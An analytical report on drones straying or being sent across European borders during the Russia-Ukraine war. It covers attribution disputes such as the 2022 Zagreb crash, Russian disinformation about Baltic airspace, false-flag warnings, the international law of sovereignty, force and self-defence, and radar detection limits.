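Suppose 50 drones stray into a country by accident in a year, and a hostile neighbour sends two more on purpose along similar routes. The government will be wrong 50 times out of 52 if it accuses the neighbour after every crossing, but it will miss both deliberate ones if it does so only when a crossing looks unusual.

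A government can pass off a deliberate crossing as an accident only if it resembles real accidents. More than 30 drones in one night attract suspicion, and so would a precise hit on a power substation. A planner who wants to preserve the excuse has to keep the crossing small, which limits what it can achieve. Uncertainty about intent also hurts honest governments, because their accidents may be mistaken for provocations.

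The simplest way for governments to exploit the uncertainty is flat denial, although the wording often covers less than it seems to. After the drone incursion into Poland, Russia's defence ministry denied planning strikes on targets there. That denial would be true if the drones had strayed by accident, but also if Russia had sent them only to test Polish radar.

Governments sometimes blame jamming or a fault, as Ukraine has repeatedly done. This explanation is probably honest in many cases, but a government that had sent a drone on purpose could give the same one.

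A government accused of sending a drone across a border can demand evidence, which puts the burden of proof on the accuser. In September 2025, Russia's chargé d'affaires in Warsaw said Poland had not shown that the drones that entered its airspace were Russian. Such a demand can be fair, but the government making it may hold the best evidence, as Russia does with its radar tracks and jammer logs.

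A government can also accuse the country the drone entered of failing to stop it or of letting it in. That country may decide to say nothing about who sent the drone.

### The Zagreb crash

A Tu-141 drone flew over Hungary for about 40 minutes and Croatia for seven before crashing in Zagreb late on 10 March 2022, some 50 metres from a student residence. It carried an aerial bomb that exploded after impact and damaged 96 vehicles, but nobody was hurt, according to Reuters' *Soviet-era drone that crashed in Croatia carried aerial bomb, experts say* (2022).

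The day after a drone crashed in Zagreb, Ukraine denied that it was Ukrainian. Markiyan Lubkivsky, an adviser to the defence minister, said it had red stars and no Ukrainian markings, and asked Croatia to find out who had made it and why it was in Zagreb (Interfax-Ukraine's *Drone downed in Zagreb is not Ukrainian*). The Russian embassy replied that the drone was made at a factory on Ukrainian territory and that Russian forces had not used the type since 1991. Neither argument was strong, because a red star could date from Soviet times and the place of manufacture doesn't show who launched a drone decades later. A week after the crash, Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, shifted the focus to NATO by asking why its members had neither seen the drone nor destroyed it.

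The public evidence favours a Ukrainian launch. Investigators found a red star and fresh traces of blue and yellow paint on the wreckage, and indicated that Ukraine had more likely launched the drone (Eastern Mirror, *Drone that crashed in Croatia carried a bomb*). Only Ukraine was actively flying the Tu-141, although Russia might have taken some out of storage (The War Zone, *Croatians say mysterious crashed Tu-141 drone tied to the Ukraine conflict*). The black box might have settled the matter, but it was too damaged to read (Total Croatia News, *Drone Crashed Due to Disrupted Automatic Landing Sequence*).

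Prosecutors blamed the drone's crash on a badly connected main parachute, which disrupted the automatic landing, according to Hina's *Drone crashed due to disrupted automatic landing sequence* (2022). The parachute fault explains why the drone hit the ground so hard, but not why it was flying over Croatia.

The Croatian government never publicly said who launched the drone. Investigators declined to do so in April 2022. That November the defence minister, Mario Banožić, told parliament that the NATO countries on the drone's route had made the operator's identity a state secret. In March 2023 he said the remaining details would have to wait until the war in Ukraine ended (Hina's *Drone crash case to be fully resolved only after Ukraine war ends* (2023)).

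Croatian members of parliament were still asking about the drone in October 2024, at a hearing on NATO's training mission for Ukraine. Boris Ruge, a senior NATO official, told them that their government had all the information, though he did not know the details himself (N1, *So far, 28 NATO members have confirmed their participation in NSATU*, 2024). Prime Minister Andrej Plenković disagreed, saying that he had never received a solid answer on whether the flight was a mistake or intentional, and that Ukraine had not replied to Croatia's questions (N1, *Prime Minister says Croatia never received a response from Ukraine*, 2024). Both men could be partly right if Croatia knew who had launched the drone but not why it came.

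Carson's theory would explain the secrecy if the drone was Russian, because naming Russia two weeks into the invasion would have brought demands for a NATO response. If it was Ukrainian, which is more likely, silence spared a friendly country embarrassment while it was being invaded. Carson writes about rivals who keep each other's secrets, but friendly governments may have a stronger motive to do so when a drone strays.

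### The claim that the Baltic states opened their airspace

Russia's most persistent counter-accusation is that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let Ukraine attack through their airspace. DFRLab's *Russian media spread rumors accusing Baltic states of drone attack* (2023) describes an earlier version, in which Russian outlets and Telegram channels suggested, without evidence, that the drones used in a 2023 attack inside Russia had come from Latvia or that Latvian and Estonian units had launched them.

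The 2026 version followed the crashes of late March. BECID's *How Russian Propaganda Fabricated a Drone Attack Narrative* (2026), a report by a Baltic centre that studies disinformation, traces how it spread. Small pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, including Baltic Antifascists, first presented the crashes as proof that the Baltic states were involved. Mash, a much larger channel with links to the Kremlin, then said that the three countries had officially opened their airspace. Its post of 26 March included a map of the supposed route through Poland and the Baltic states, according to DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026). State television repeated the claim as breaking news, and it spread to TikTok and to some politicians in Estonia. The story looked better sourced at each step, although the outlets were mostly repeating one another.

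Latvia's defence ministry called this a "large-scale, coordinated information operation", according to Meduza's *Last week, Ukrainian drones reportedly landed in Latvia, Estonia, and Lithuania* (2026). Latvia also formally accused Moscow of disinformation and demanded a retraction (Re:Baltica's *How Russian propaganda created the tale of Baltic's opening the skies*).

The claim became official Russian policy on 19 May, when Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, said that Ukraine already had air corridors through the Baltic states and now planned to launch drones from their territory. It said that Ukrainian drone troops had arrived at Latvian bases, that it knew the coordinates of Latvia's "decision-making centers", and that NATO membership would not protect the country from retribution (Meduza's *Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service claims Ukraine is planning to launch drones*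 (2026)). The Baltic Times' *Russia is lying about Ukraine's strikes on Russia from Latvia* lists the five bases the SVR named: Ādaži, Sēlija, Lielvārde, Daugavpils and Jēkabpils. The investigative outlet VSquare described the statement as an "injection of authority", because Telegram channels could now cite an intelligence service for claims they had been making since March.

Russia's UN ambassador took the accusation to the Security Council the same week and warned that Russia would fire back. Latvia's envoy called it "pure fiction", according to Reuters. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, said Russia was lying, and Ukraine's foreign ministry also rejected the claim (European Pravda's *Ukraine and Latvia dismiss Russian claims of strikes being prepared* (2026)). On 20 May Latvia summoned the head of the Russian embassy and repeated in a note of protest that it had not consented to any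 such use of its territory or airspace (Meduza's *Latvia summons Russian diplomat over Moscow's claim that Ukraine plans drone strikes* (2026)). Finland had already treated the Ukrainian drones that reached it as violations of its territory.

Several facts count against the Russian claim. Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones towards north-west Russia, and a corridor would have taken many of them over Baltic towns, where residents notice even single drones. A NATO jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia on the day of the SVR statement, and Latvia's government had just fallen over its failure to stop such drones. An anonymous Swedish military source accused Ukraine of flying drones along the Baltic border to deter Russian fire, but this doesn't support the claim either, because drones allowed into Baltic airspace would not need to stay outside it.

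Russia could produce much better evidence if the corridors existed. The SVR said that modern intelligence can establish the coordinates of a drone's launch site, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia invents Ukrainian strikes from Latvia*. Russian radars should also have recorded drones arriving from Estonia and Latvia. Those tracks would be far stronger evidence than Mash's map, although they would show only that the drones had used the airspace, not that anyone had agreed to it. The drone that crossed Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia on 10 November 2026 before flying into Russia took roughly the route the accusation depends on, but there is no sign that those four countries let it through.

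Observers disagree about why Moscow makes the claim. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thinks Moscow is preparing a pretext for aggression (Euromaidan Press' *Russia prepares the ground for Baltic aggression* (2026)). A Baltic security official told Reuters that the rhetoric was mainly for Russians at home and distracted them from Russia's trouble stopping Ukrainian drones. More worryingly, Lithuanian intelligence officials have suggested that Moscow mistakenly believes the claim (Meduza's *Lithuanian defense minister warns of possible Russian strikes on Baltic countries*). If they are right, the Baltic denials matter to Moscow as well as to the public, and sharing evidence with Moscow privately might do more good than another public rebuttal.

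The story also benefited from events that Russia hadn't staged. Re:Baltica's *NATO Membership Will Not Protect You* (2026) notes that repeated drone alerts, a strike on an oil depot and power outages in Latvia in May were not parts of a single Russian operation. In July, when Ukrainian specialists were due to come to share their experience of stopping drones, Russian propaganda claimed they were coordinating attacks on Russia, according to BECID's *Hot Report July 2026* (2026). The title of DFRLab's 2026 study indicates that the campaign made little headway in Europe but had more success in the Global South.

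### Warnings of a false-flag attack

Russia could use Ukrainian drones that crash on its territory in a false-flag operation, an attack staged to look like someone else's work. On 20 July 2026 Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that Russia had recovered a significant number of Ukrainian attack drones and could use them for provocations against its neighbours (European Pravda's *Poland to discuss threat of Russian provocation using intercepted Ukrainian drones* (2026)).

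On 6 August, Lithuanian defence minister Robertas Kaunas said his country had data that Russia was considering attacks on critical infrastructure in the Baltic region. He said Russia would probably use Ukrainian-made drones, and he expected its aim to be to discredit Ukraine and weaken NATO's support for it (Farrell, 2026, *Russia could use Ukrainian drones in false-flag strike against Baltic infrastructure*).

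The governments took the risk seriously enough to commit money and troops. Lithuania sent soldiers to help guard its liquefied gas terminal, an oil terminal, the power link with Poland and the Kruonis hydroelectric plant. Latvia tightened security at a dam near Riga and at the Inčukalns underground gas storage facility, according to European Pravda's *Media reveal how Poland and Baltic states are preparing* (2026). Media also reported that the United States had warned Warsaw of a possible armed provocation.

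The public evidence was thin, however. The ministers cited intelligence but published no intercepted order, photograph of a rebuilt drone or list of targets. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on defence technology, said that Russia collects fallen Ukrainian drones and repairs or copies them, which is evidence of its ability more than of its plans. Kaunas himself called the use of a reassembled drone a "theoretical possibility" and said nothing suggested an imminent attack (Peseckyte, 2026, *Russia might use fake Ukrainian drones to target Baltic infrastructure, Lithuania warns*).

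In *A Possible Russian False-Flag Drone Operation in the Baltic States*, the Lithuanian ambassador Eitvydas Bajarūnas considers such an operation plausible because Russia has the means and a political motive. But he writes that the public information doesn't support rating the immediate risk of a specific, already authorised attack as high. He also describes another version, in which Russia attacks something on its own territory and accuses a Baltic state of helping.

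No government appears to have publicly identified such an attack between the warnings and early December 2026. Armed drones entered the Baltic states in that period, but officials described them as probable strays. The lack of an identified attack doesn't show that the warnings were wrong. Russia may never have decided to act, or the guards and publicity may have deterred it. One of the supposed strays may also have been staged, though there is no evidence of this.

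### A diverted drone or a relaunched one?

Wreckage does little to show whether Russia jammed a Ukrainian drone or captured, repaired and relaunched it. The airframe, engine and wiring are Ukrainian in both cases, so finding them favors neither explanation. Investigators would need evidence of what happened to the drone after it left the factory.

| Evidence | Diverted drone | Relaunched drone |
|---|---|---|
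| Parts | Ukrainian | Ukrainian, perhaps with repairs or replacements |
| Serial number | one that Ukraine launched that night | one that Ukraine lost earlier, a false one or none |
| Stored waypoints | a target in Russia | the place it hit |
| Fuel used | several hours' worth | possibly very little |
| Impact | usually a field, forest or lake | a chosen target |
| Ukrainian attack nearby | almost always | likely, if the planners want cover |

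It would be fairly easy to judge where an intact drone was launched. Auvere in Estonia is about 900 km from north-eastern Ukraine, or five hours' flight at 180 km/h, while a drone relaunched from 90 km away would need half an hour. A nearly full tank would therefore be hard to reconcile with a flight from Ukraine. But a successful attack would probably destroy the tank and the memory chip, and might destroy the serial number too.

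The target can provide evidence even when little of the drone survives. It is very hard to steer a drone onto a particular site by spoofing, so a direct hit on a transformer would be some evidence of a relaunch. It would not be proof, because a drone apparently hit the Auvere chimney by accident.

Ukraine's records would be the best check. If the serial number belonged to a drone that Ukraine had launched at Ust-Luga six weeks earlier, the drone could not simply have been diverted in flight. Sceptics could reply that Ukraine had an interest in altering its records. Ukraine could largely meet that objection by giving allies a sealed list of each night's serial numbers before anyone knew which drones had strayed.

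The warnings also give Ukraine and its supporters an excuse. If a stray Ukrainian drone destroyed a substation, they could call it a Russian false flag, and the wreckage would provide little evidence against that claim.

### Naming a culprit early, late or never

A quick statement can reach people before a false one does. Bajarūnas argues that a few hours of uncertainty after an attack could let Russia dominate the discussion, whereas a technical investigation takes much longer. BECID thinks the open-airspace story spread partly because it appeared before verified information was available.

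Quick identification has not always helped, though. Latvia's military identified the Krāslava drone the day it crashed, but Mash still published its map the next day. Mash's claim was about consent and depended on the drones being Ukrainian, so the correct identification of the drone's origin even suited its story.

Early statements are also more likely to be wrong. According to the Croatian government, NATO's secretary general described the drone as unarmed days after the Zagreb crash, and Plenković had to correct him. In November 2022, after a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy immediately blamed Russia. The next day, Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile. This mistake was much more dangerous because NATO governments could have retaliated against the wrong country if they had acted on it.

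Waiting reduces that risk, but a finding that comes seven or thirteen months later can't calm people on the night of an explosion and has little deterrent value.

Governments can avoid much of this trade-off by answering different questions at different times. They can name a drone's origin within a day if the debris is good enough to identify it, say that they don't yet know the cause, and wait for evidence before making claims about intent. Finland did roughly this in 2026, when it named one drone's origin almost at once and the cause only months later.

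Never naming the country responsible protects intelligence sources and spares a friendly government from blame. Carson argues that it can also reduce pressure for a large response to a small incident. The Croatian case suggests that secrecy keeps causing problems after its benefits fade. By late 2024, a Ukrainian admission would hardly have endangered Western support for Kyiv, but the secrecy still left Croatia's prime minister and a NATO official publicly contradicting each other about what Croatia knew.

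## When does a stray drone break international law or count as an attack?

Governments choose their words about stray drones carefully, partly because some words have legal consequences. A state that suffers any breach of international law can demand reparation and take countermeasures. These are normally unlawful steps, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that the law allows as pressure on the responsible state. Countermeasures can't include force. A state can use force in self-defence only if there is an armed attack.

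| Threshold | Main rule | Must the act be intentional? | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of sovereignty | Chicago Convention and customary law | no | protest, reparation, countermeasures |
| Use of force | UN Charter, Article 2(4) | disputed | the same, with a graver accusation |
| Armed attack | UN Charter, Article 51 | disputed, though the main court ruling suggests yes | force in self-defence, if necessary and proportionate |

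### Sovereignty over airspace

Almost every stray drone breaches the sovereignty of the country it enters. Article 1 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, recognises that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Most of the convention covers only civil aircraft, but Article 3 forbids military and other state aircraft from flying over another country without its permission. Völkerrechtsblog's *Testing NATO's Resolve* treats military drones as a special type of military aircraft under Article 3.

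An armed drone that enters Romania breaches Romanian sovereignty whether the entry is deliberate or caused by a navigational error, as JURIST's *Romania dispatch* (2026) explains. Force majeure, the legal excuse for some events beyond a state's control, applies only narrowly.

Governments can therefore allege a breach of sovereignty before they know why a drone entered their territory. On 29 May 2026, a Russian Geran-2 hit an apartment building in Galați, a Romanian city on the Danube, and injured two people. President Nicușor Dan suggested that Ukrainian air defences had hit the drone and changed its course. Romania's foreign ministry called the incident a serious violation of international law, which would be accurate even if Ukrainian fire had diverted the drone.

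### When is a crossing a use of force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force "against the territorial integrity or political independence" of another state. Physical damage normally counts as force unless it is very slight. Schmitt and Klonowska (2026), in *Ukrainian drone incursions into Baltic states, Russian electronic warfare countermeasures*, think the damage to the Rēzekne oil tanks and the Auvere chimney was clearly serious enough.

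A drone that damages nothing is a harder case. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, treated American reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua as a breach of sovereignty, not a use of force. But an armed drone can do much more harm than a reconnaissance plane, and Schmitt and Klonowska lean towards calling its entry a use of force even if it never explodes. Just Security's *Legally Available Options in Response to Russia's Penetrations of NATO Airspace* (2025) proposes judging each case by the aircraft's weapons, route and behaviour and the political tension at the time. It concludes that Poland and Romania could reasonably have treated the crossings of September 2025 as uses of force. Two governments weighing these factors could still reach opposite conclusions about the same flight.

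Lawyers also disagree about whether an accident can violate Article 2(4). Van Benthem and Schmitt (2026), in *Drones over Europe*, examine this dispute in light of the Galați strike. They think the word "against" suggests that a state must direct the force at another state. Governments negotiating the UN's 1974 definition of aggression also wanted to exclude accidents and mistakes.

Other scholars, including Marko Milanovic and Russell Buchan, see strong reasons for an objective test. Article 2(4) doesn't mention intent, and the general law of state responsibility requires intent only where the rule in question does. An objective test would also help the injured state, which can rarely get evidence of what a foreign crew intended. Erin Pobjie takes a middle position, arguing that the text suggests the state must at least have intended the act, but neither requires nor excludes an intention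 to cause the harm.

Recklessness might be enough to make a stray drone a use of force. Schmitt and Klonowska argue that Russia's jamming could count as force against the Baltic states if Russia knew, or should have known, that it would probably send armed drones there and took no precautions. Schmitt is more hesitant in the article with Van Benthem. Russia knows that Ukrainian defences sometimes deflect its drones into other countries, so a recklessness test might turn every Russian launch into a use of force against Ukraine's neighbours. The test could also apply to Ukraine's own launches towards the Gulf of Finland. A narrower test would solve much of this problem, for example by counting only dangers that a state could easily have avoided, such as a route over a border town when a safer one was available.

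Governments' behaviour somewhat supports the view that intent matters. When Van Benthem and Schmitt wrote, no state had accused Russia of violating the prohibition on force at Galați. Officials usually speak of airspace violations, provocations or threats. But this is weak evidence of their legal views. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Wake-Up Call on the Danube*, Romania for years made a calculated choice to call the crossings spillover. The label spared Romania from having to respond as if to an attack, and it gave Moscow no pretext to say that NATO had joined the war.

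### The "scale and effects" test

The leading case on armed attacks is Nicaragua's suit against the United States, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had mined Nicaraguan waters and supported the Contra rebels. It said it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaragua, so the court had to decide whether Nicaragua had carried out an armed attack on any of them.

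The judgment reserves the term "armed attack" for "the most grave forms of the use of force". A state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it one, rather than a "mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out. The court also held that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, although it may be unlawful in other ways.

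The court set no minimum number of deaths and did not define a frontier incident. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held in 2005 that local border clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even if people died. By these standards, most single drones fall well short of an armed attack. Schmitt and Klonowska conclude that none of the Baltic incidents up to May 2026 was one.

The United States rejects the distinction between a use of force and an armed attack, and says that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. On that view, the Rēzekne and Auvere strikes could both justify self-defence if they were uses of force, which depends on the disputed role of intent.

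A state doesn't need to prove an armed attack to destroy a drone over its own territory. Just Security argues that the state may destroy it as ordinary law enforcement, because nobody is on board, and that allies may help if the state consents. The armed-attack test matters much more if a government wants to strike the drone's launch site or a jammer in Russia.

### Can a mistaken strike be an armed attack?

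The International Court of Justice (2003) came closest to answering this question in the Oil Platforms case. In October 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, a missile hit a Kuwaiti tanker flying the American flag. The US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms three days later, and attacked more the following April after a mine damaged an American warship. Iran sued, and the court held that the United States had not proved that it was responding to an armed attack by Iran.

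The court reasoned partly from intent. The missile had allegedly come from more than 100 km away, so the court thought its crew could not have aimed it at that particular ship. It also found no proof that Iran had laid an earlier mine with the "specific intention" of harming the American-flagged ship that struck it, or other American vessels. If the same test applies to drones and Dan's account is right, the Galați strike was not an armed attack on Romania, and would not have been one even if it had killed many people.

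The ruling can also be read more narrowly. The court had to decide whether anyone had attacked the United States in waters full of other countries' ships. It said the missile's crew had simply programmed it to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. Firing it that way could still have been an attack on Kuwait. On this reading, a state that scattered armed drones over Poland could not escape responsibility by showing that it hadn't chosen a specific target there.

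Some scholars reject the court's approach altogether. *The Oil Platforms Case*, an academic article on the judgment, concludes that the court dealt inadequately with the law of self-defence. Just Security argues that the state making the threats should bear the risk of a misunderstanding. It says Poland and Romania could reasonably have treated the September 2025 crossings as armed attacks whether or not Russia intended one, although it finds this argument hardest to make for the single drone that entered Romania. The European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* similarly argues that Poland could not know whether a drone was armed until it hit something.

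These arguments are strongest while the drone is still flying. Poland's commanders had to decide how to respond a year before prosecutors found that the great majority of the drones carried no explosives. A reasonable fear at the time can justify shooting a drone down, but it doesn't prove that an armed attack took place when the incident is judged later with more evidence.

Self-defence also has to be necessary, and there is nothing left to repel once a lone stray drone has crashed. In the Nicaragua case, the court faulted the United States for acting months after El Salvador's army had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. A government that waited months for proof, as Estonia did over the Auvere drone and Poland over its incursion, would struggle to show that it still needed to use force, unless it expected further attacks.

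### Can small incidents add up?

Some lawyers argue that a series of small attacks can together amount to an armed attack. Otherwise, a hostile state could send one armed drone a week and never cross the threshold. Critics worry that a government could store up old grievances to justify a large strike. Such a strike would look much more like a reprisal than self-defence, and states have a duty not to use force in reprisal.

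The court has left open the possibility that several incidents could together amount to an armed attack, but has never found that they did. In 1986 it considered whether Nicaraguan incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica might qualify "singly or collectively", but said it had too little information about their circumstances and motives. In 2003 it held that the incidents the United States complained of did not amount to an armed attack, even taken together.

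Adding incidents together makes most sense when the same state caused them as part of one campaign. If all 33 Russian drones in the Romanian defence ministry's July tally had strayed by accident, there would be 33 breaches of sovereignty and a good argument that Russia was reckless, but it would be odd to call them one attack. A Baltic government that wanted to count Ukrainian drones would also have to show that Russia had deliberately diverted them. A long series of incidents can itself be evidence of a plan, but only if accidents don't explain it equally well.

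### NATO's Article 5

Article 5 of NATO's treaty also uses the term "armed attack" and refers to Article 51 of the UN Charter. European Pravda's *What is the goal of Russia's mass drone attack on Poland* (2025) therefore applies the Nicaragua test to Article 5 and concludes that not every act of aggression against a member counts as an armed attack.

The decision is still political, because the allies make it by consensus and no court rules on it beforehand. A member can also choose to invoke Article 4 instead of Article 5, as Türkiye did in 2015 and 2020 and Poland did in September 2025. The German Marshall Fund's *The Kremlin Again Tests NATO's Frontline* notes that invoking one article does not automatically lead to the other.

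NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The allies first made the decision conditional on a finding that the attack had come from abroad, then confirmed it three weeks later. They could do the same after a serious drone strike, which would let them show unity before investigators finished.

How the victim state describes an incident also matters in law. Under the Nicaragua judgment, other states can use force in collective self-defence only if the victim has declared that it was attacked and asked for help. The court found that what the three neighbouring governments had said at the time didn't support the American claim. After Galați, Romania's military said the strike was not an attack on the country. While Bucharest held to that, its allies had no basis for using force against Russia on its behalf. Romania asked for a meeting of the UN Security Council,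 where Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, said the Council had never before had to address Russia injuring civilians in a neighbouring country through its air attacks on Ukraine (*Statement by H.E. Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, UN Security Council briefing*).

### What neutral states must do

Neutrality law gives states outside a war both rights and duties. The Hague Conventions of 1907 make neutral territory inviolable, and later rules apply the same principle to airspace. In return, a neutral state must not let either side use its territory for military operations.

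A neutral state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent or end an intrusion by a warring state's aircraft, according to a 2013 air warfare manual quoted in Just Security. If it can, it should make the aircraft land and hold it and its crew until the war ends. If the aircraft doesn't comply, the neutral state may shoot it down, as Switzerland did to both Allied and Axis aircraft in the Second World War. An attack drone has no crew and generally can't obey an order to land, so a neutral state that detects one has few options other than watching it or destroying it.

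A neutral state's duty to stop drones from crossing its airspace depends on the means it has. If Moldova's radars miss a drone, or it has no weapon that can reach one, Moldova has not breached its neutrality. Its legal position would be much weaker if it could stop both sides' drones but stopped only Russian ones.

Schmitt and Klonowska also consider whether Russian jamming violates Baltic neutrality if the diversions are accidental. They draw on an expert manual on cyber operations, under which unforeseeable spillover is lawful and foreseeable spillover is weighed against military need. They call the May incidents a close case but think the better conclusion is that Russia violated neutrality, because the crossings of March 2026 should have alerted it to the risk.

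NATO members that arm Ukraine are harder to classify. The traditional rules forbid neutral governments from supplying weapons to either side. Some lawyers therefore argue that these countries have lost their neutral status, while others say that a neutral state may favour the victim of aggression. According to Just Security, the prevailing view is that the affected NATO states remain neutral.

Even if arming Ukraine breaches neutrality, that doesn't necessarily allow Russia to attack the suppliers, because a breach of neutrality is not automatically an armed attack. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that even supplying weapons to rebels was not an armed attack, and helping a state defend itself should be easier to justify than arming rebels.

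Moldova's constitution declares permanent neutrality and bars foreign troops from the country, although Russian soldiers remain in the breakaway region of Transnistria without Moldova's consent. Under the Hague rules, resisting a violation of neutrality, even by force, is not a hostile act. Buying a radar or an interceptor for that purpose is therefore consistent with neutrality, though some Moldovan politicians object that Western military aid is incompatible with it. Letting Ukraine shoot down Russian drones from Moldovan soil would be much riskier, because one of the warring sides would then be fighting from neutral territory.

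### Russia's argument for striking the Baltic states

Sergei Shoigu, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, said on 16 April 2026 that Ukrainian drones were reaching Russia through Finnish and Baltic airspace either because Western air defences were extremely ineffective or because Finland and the Baltic states were deliberately letting the drones through. In the second case, he said, Article 51 would apply (Zadorozhnyy, *Russia threatens action against Finland, Baltics if Ukrainian drones strike*).

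Russia has produced no good evidence that any of these governments consented, and the Nordic and Baltic ministers denied it in the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2026). Even if they had consented, Shoigu's argument would face a serious legal problem. The UN's definition of aggression covers a state that lets another use its territory for an attack, but only if the attack is itself an act of aggression. Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, and the Charter gives no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. Russia would have to show that the particular Ukrainian strikes went beyond what self-defence allows.

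Neutrality law would give Russia a better argument, because its traditional rules treat both sides alike, whoever started the war. A neutral that opened its airspace only to Ukraine would breach its duty. If it then refused to stop the Ukrainian forces there, the older law would let Russia act against them. An aggressor can probably no longer rely on this rule, since the UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Even if it can, the rule would cover drones in flight and their launch crews, not the "decision-making centres" in Latvia that Russia's foreign intelligence service threatened.

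A Baltic state that openly fought alongside Ukraine would become a party to the war. Its military sites would then be legitimate targets under the laws of war, though a Russian attack would still violate the UN Charter. Lawyers disagree about whether a state becomes a party just by opening its airspace.

Shoigu's other explanation, weak air defence, would give Russia no right to strike. The threats themselves may be unlawful. Latvia's UN ambassador called the Russian intelligence service's May statement an open threat of force (*Statement by H.E. Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, UN Security Council briefing on Ukraine*). The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. If the self-defence argument under Article 51 fails, threatening to strike Latvia violates Article 2(4), as a strike would.

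### Three invented crossings

An unarmed decoy that runs out of fuel and lands in a field in a NATO country, damaging only some wheat, has breached that country's sovereignty. Few lawyers would call it a use of force, and it falls far short of an armed attack. The government can protest and seek compensation for the wheat. If evidence proved that the crew had sent the decoy to test radars, the breach would be more hostile and perhaps an implied threat, but still not an armed attack.

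Suppose a drone with a 50 kg warhead hits an occupied flat and kills four people. Its crew had aimed it at a port across the river, but shrapnel from the defenders' missile bent its tail. This is again a breach of sovereignty. The damage is serious enough for a use of force, but whether the strike counts as one depends on the dispute about intent. Under the Oil Platforms test, it is probably not an armed attack, because nobody meant to harm the country that was hit.

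If the drone's memory showed that the crew had entered the coordinates of the flat, the strike would clearly be a use of force, and many governments would also call it an armed attack. The Nicaragua test leaves some doubt about whether a single strike on one building qualifies as an armed attack, but the court said in 2003 that the mining of a single warship might be enough. The victim state would still have to show that using force in response was necessary, for example because it had good reason to expect more strikes.

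Finally, suppose twenty drones cross in one night. While they are in the air, the government can't tell whether they are armed, so it has good grounds for shooting them down. In the morning, searchers find twenty unarmed decoys in forests and fields. Because the drones had little effect despite their number, an armed attack would be hard to establish even if the crossing was deliberate, and harder still if a single jammer had diverted them all by accident.

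If instead ten of the drones carried warheads and their stored waypoints were air bases, that would be an armed attack on most views, even if the defenders shot down nine and the tenth missed. A successful defence doesn't remove a state's right to self-defence. The same twenty drones could therefore be anything from a breach of sovereignty to grounds for invoking Article 5, depending on what they carried and where their crews had sent them. The government might not learn either fact until long after it had to decide how to respond.

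## How do governments respond while a drone is in their airspace?

At 09:39 on 24 July 2026, Romanian military radar detected an aircraft over the Black Sea, about 20 km east of the port of Sulina. Eighty-three minutes later, according to times published by the defence ministry, a Romanian F-16 destroyed it near the village of Padina, some 200 km to the west. It was the first drone Romania had shot down over its own territory.

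Two Italian Typhoon fighters took off at 09:48. The drone flew inland via Brăila, a city of about 150,000 people, and Fetești, where Romania has an F-16 base. Two F-16s left that base at 10:56 and one fired at 11:02, according to thepublic.info's *A Romanian F-16 shot down a drone that had violated its airspace*. The Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Drone Neutralized by Romanian Air Force Pilot in National Airspace* reports that the drone came down on unpopulated land. Hürriyet Daily News' *Romania shoots down drone in its airspace for first time* quotes President Nicușor Dan as saying the pilot could fire because the area was uninhabited. About half an hour after the strike, Dan said specialist teams were already surveying the area (Euromaidan Press' *From escorting to firing* (2026)).

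The Italian jets took off 74 minutes before the shot, so getting fighters into the air was not the main delay. Much of the time was probably spent identifying the drone and waiting for a safe place to bring it down.

### Why radar misses some drones

A radar transmits a pulse and measures the echo. The pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. A radar's maximum range therefore depends on the fourth root of how much the target reflects. If a radar can detect an airliner at 400 km, it can detect a small drone that reflects a thousandth as much only within 400 ÷ 1,000^¼, or about 71 km.

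The curve of the Earth can reduce the warning time further. For a radar antenna 20 metres up, a drone flying at 50 metres comes into view at about 48 km. If the radar is 40 km inside the border, its operators can detect the drone only 8 km before it crosses, which is less than three minutes' flight at 180 km/h. Hills and forests shorten the warning time even more.

Radars also have to separate aircraft from birds, cars and swaying trees. They do this largely by discarding echoes from objects that move slowly towards or away from the antenna. A drone flying straight at the radar at 180 km/h passes this filter. If it flies at 80 degrees to the radar's line of sight, it approaches at only 31 km/h (180 × cos 80°), and the filter may remove it. Operators can loosen the filter, but this causes more false alarms, such as the weather balloon that set off an air-raid warning near Vilnius in June 2026.

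Any of these limits could explain how an armed drone entered Lithuania undetected in May 2026. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres would have a line of sight to a drone at 50 metres from up to about 420 km away, but keeping such an aircraft up day and night is expensive. Ukraine also tracks drones with thousands of microphones that pick up their engines. Each covers only a few kilometres, so a country needs many of them.

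### Identifying the drone and warning people

Pilots usually have to get close to identify a drone, which is hard because their jets are much faster. A jet flying at 400 km/h closes on a drone flying at 180 km/h at 61 metres per second. If the pilot can make out the drone's shape from 500 metres, they have about eight seconds to look before the jet passes it. An infrared camera helps, especially at night, but the pilot may still need several passes.

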